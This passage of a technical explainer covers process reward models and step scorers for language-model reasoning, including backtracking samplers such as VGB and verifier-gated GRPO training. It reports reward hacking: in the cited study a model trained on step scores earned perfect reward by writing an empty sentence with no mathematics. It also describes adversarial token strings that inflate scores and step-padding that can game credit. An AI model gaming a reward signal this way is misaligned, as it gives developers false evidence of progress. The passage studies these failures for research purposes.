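The factor L can also be large. If everything depends on the last step, as with a proof that is either complete or worthless, that step can change V̂ by a factor of up to e^20 when β = 0.05, so L⁶ can be as large as e^120.

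### Backtracking with a true final score

A small Bellman error is sufficient for a scorer to be useful, but not necessary. An error of 1/H per step compounds to a factor of at most e (about 2.7) over a whole response. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) assume only that V̂ is within a constant factor of V* everywhere. A scorer that is always within a factor of 2 satisfies this, even if its errors vary sharply from step to step.

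Simple step-by-step sampling can still fail with such a scorer. In one of their examples, the base model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and a response is correct if it contains no c. Suppose V̂ is 10% too high whenever the last letter is a. Then 52.4% of the sampler's letters are a's, instead of 50%. Over 10,000 letters, that is about 5,240 a's, nearly five standard deviations above the target policy's average of 5,000. Every response is correct, but very few are typical of the target policy.

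The algorithm VGB corrects this by sometimes deleting its last step. At each move, it either adds a step, with probability proportional to the step's probability under the base model times the new score, or deletes the last one, with probability proportional to the current score. In the long run, each complete response therefore appears in proportion to its base probability times its true final weight. Errors in the scores of partial responses affect only how long the algorithm takes to reach these proportions.

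For H = 100 steps and a scorer accurate to within a factor of 2, the bounds come to about 2.6 × 10^8 moves per complete response, ignoring logarithmic factors. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that converging to the target policy requires the true final score.

### When training exploits the scorer

These results take the scorer's accuracy as given, but training can destroy it by moving the model towards responses that the scorer overrates. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the 2024 AIME, using only learned step scores as the reward. With one scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%, or about one problem in 30. With another, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. That scorer is designed to find the first wrong step, and the model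 had learned to write only a sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, which contained no mathematics and so no mathematical errors.

Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, and the average reward from the first scorer fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model averaged 0.246, so they attribute 43% of the gain to style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but with accuracy this low, that remainder is weak evidence of better reasoning.

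The experiment shows that step scores can rise to nearly perfect levels while the model gets no better at solving AIME problems. It doesn't show that the step scores prevented improvement, because a model this small might not have learned from true scores either. Testing a scorer before training may not reveal the problem. When Tiwari and colleagues searched for meaningless strings of tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions, the scorer that best resisted this attack was the one that later gave full marks to the empty sentence.

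One reply is that developers can still check the final answer. An empty sentence may get a perfect step score, but it always fails a true final check. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses this check in GRPO training. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, only the final check counts. If every answer is wrong, ordinary GRPO has nothing to learn from, so *VeriGate* uses the learned step scores instead. On a hard set of maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter model produced all-wrong groups for 79.2% of prompts before training and 77.5% after one round of ordinary GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues report that their method raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

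When the final check returns 0 for every response in a group, it gives the model no direction, so VeriGate uses step scores instead. It compares these scores within the group, so inflating them all equally has no effect. But it credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a wrong solution padded with 20 harmless steps can earn more credit than a wrong solution with five good ones. The final check can't correct this until the model produces a right answer to compare with the padded ones.

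The final score also has to be accurate. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a run in which a small learned model scored the final answers. After about 450 training iterations, its rewards diverged sharply from those of GPT-4o, the reference, and training eventually collapsed. In some settings, steps can be scored exactly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), for example, turns written policies into programs that check both a decision and the reasons given for it.

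Even a perfect final check corrects only responses that the model completes. If a step scorer overrates a bad start, the finished response fails the check, which exposes the error. If it gives a good start a score near 0, the sampler almost never continues from there, so the correct answer rarely reaches the final check. Agrawal and colleagues found that many correct solutions to the hard maths problems received low step scores.
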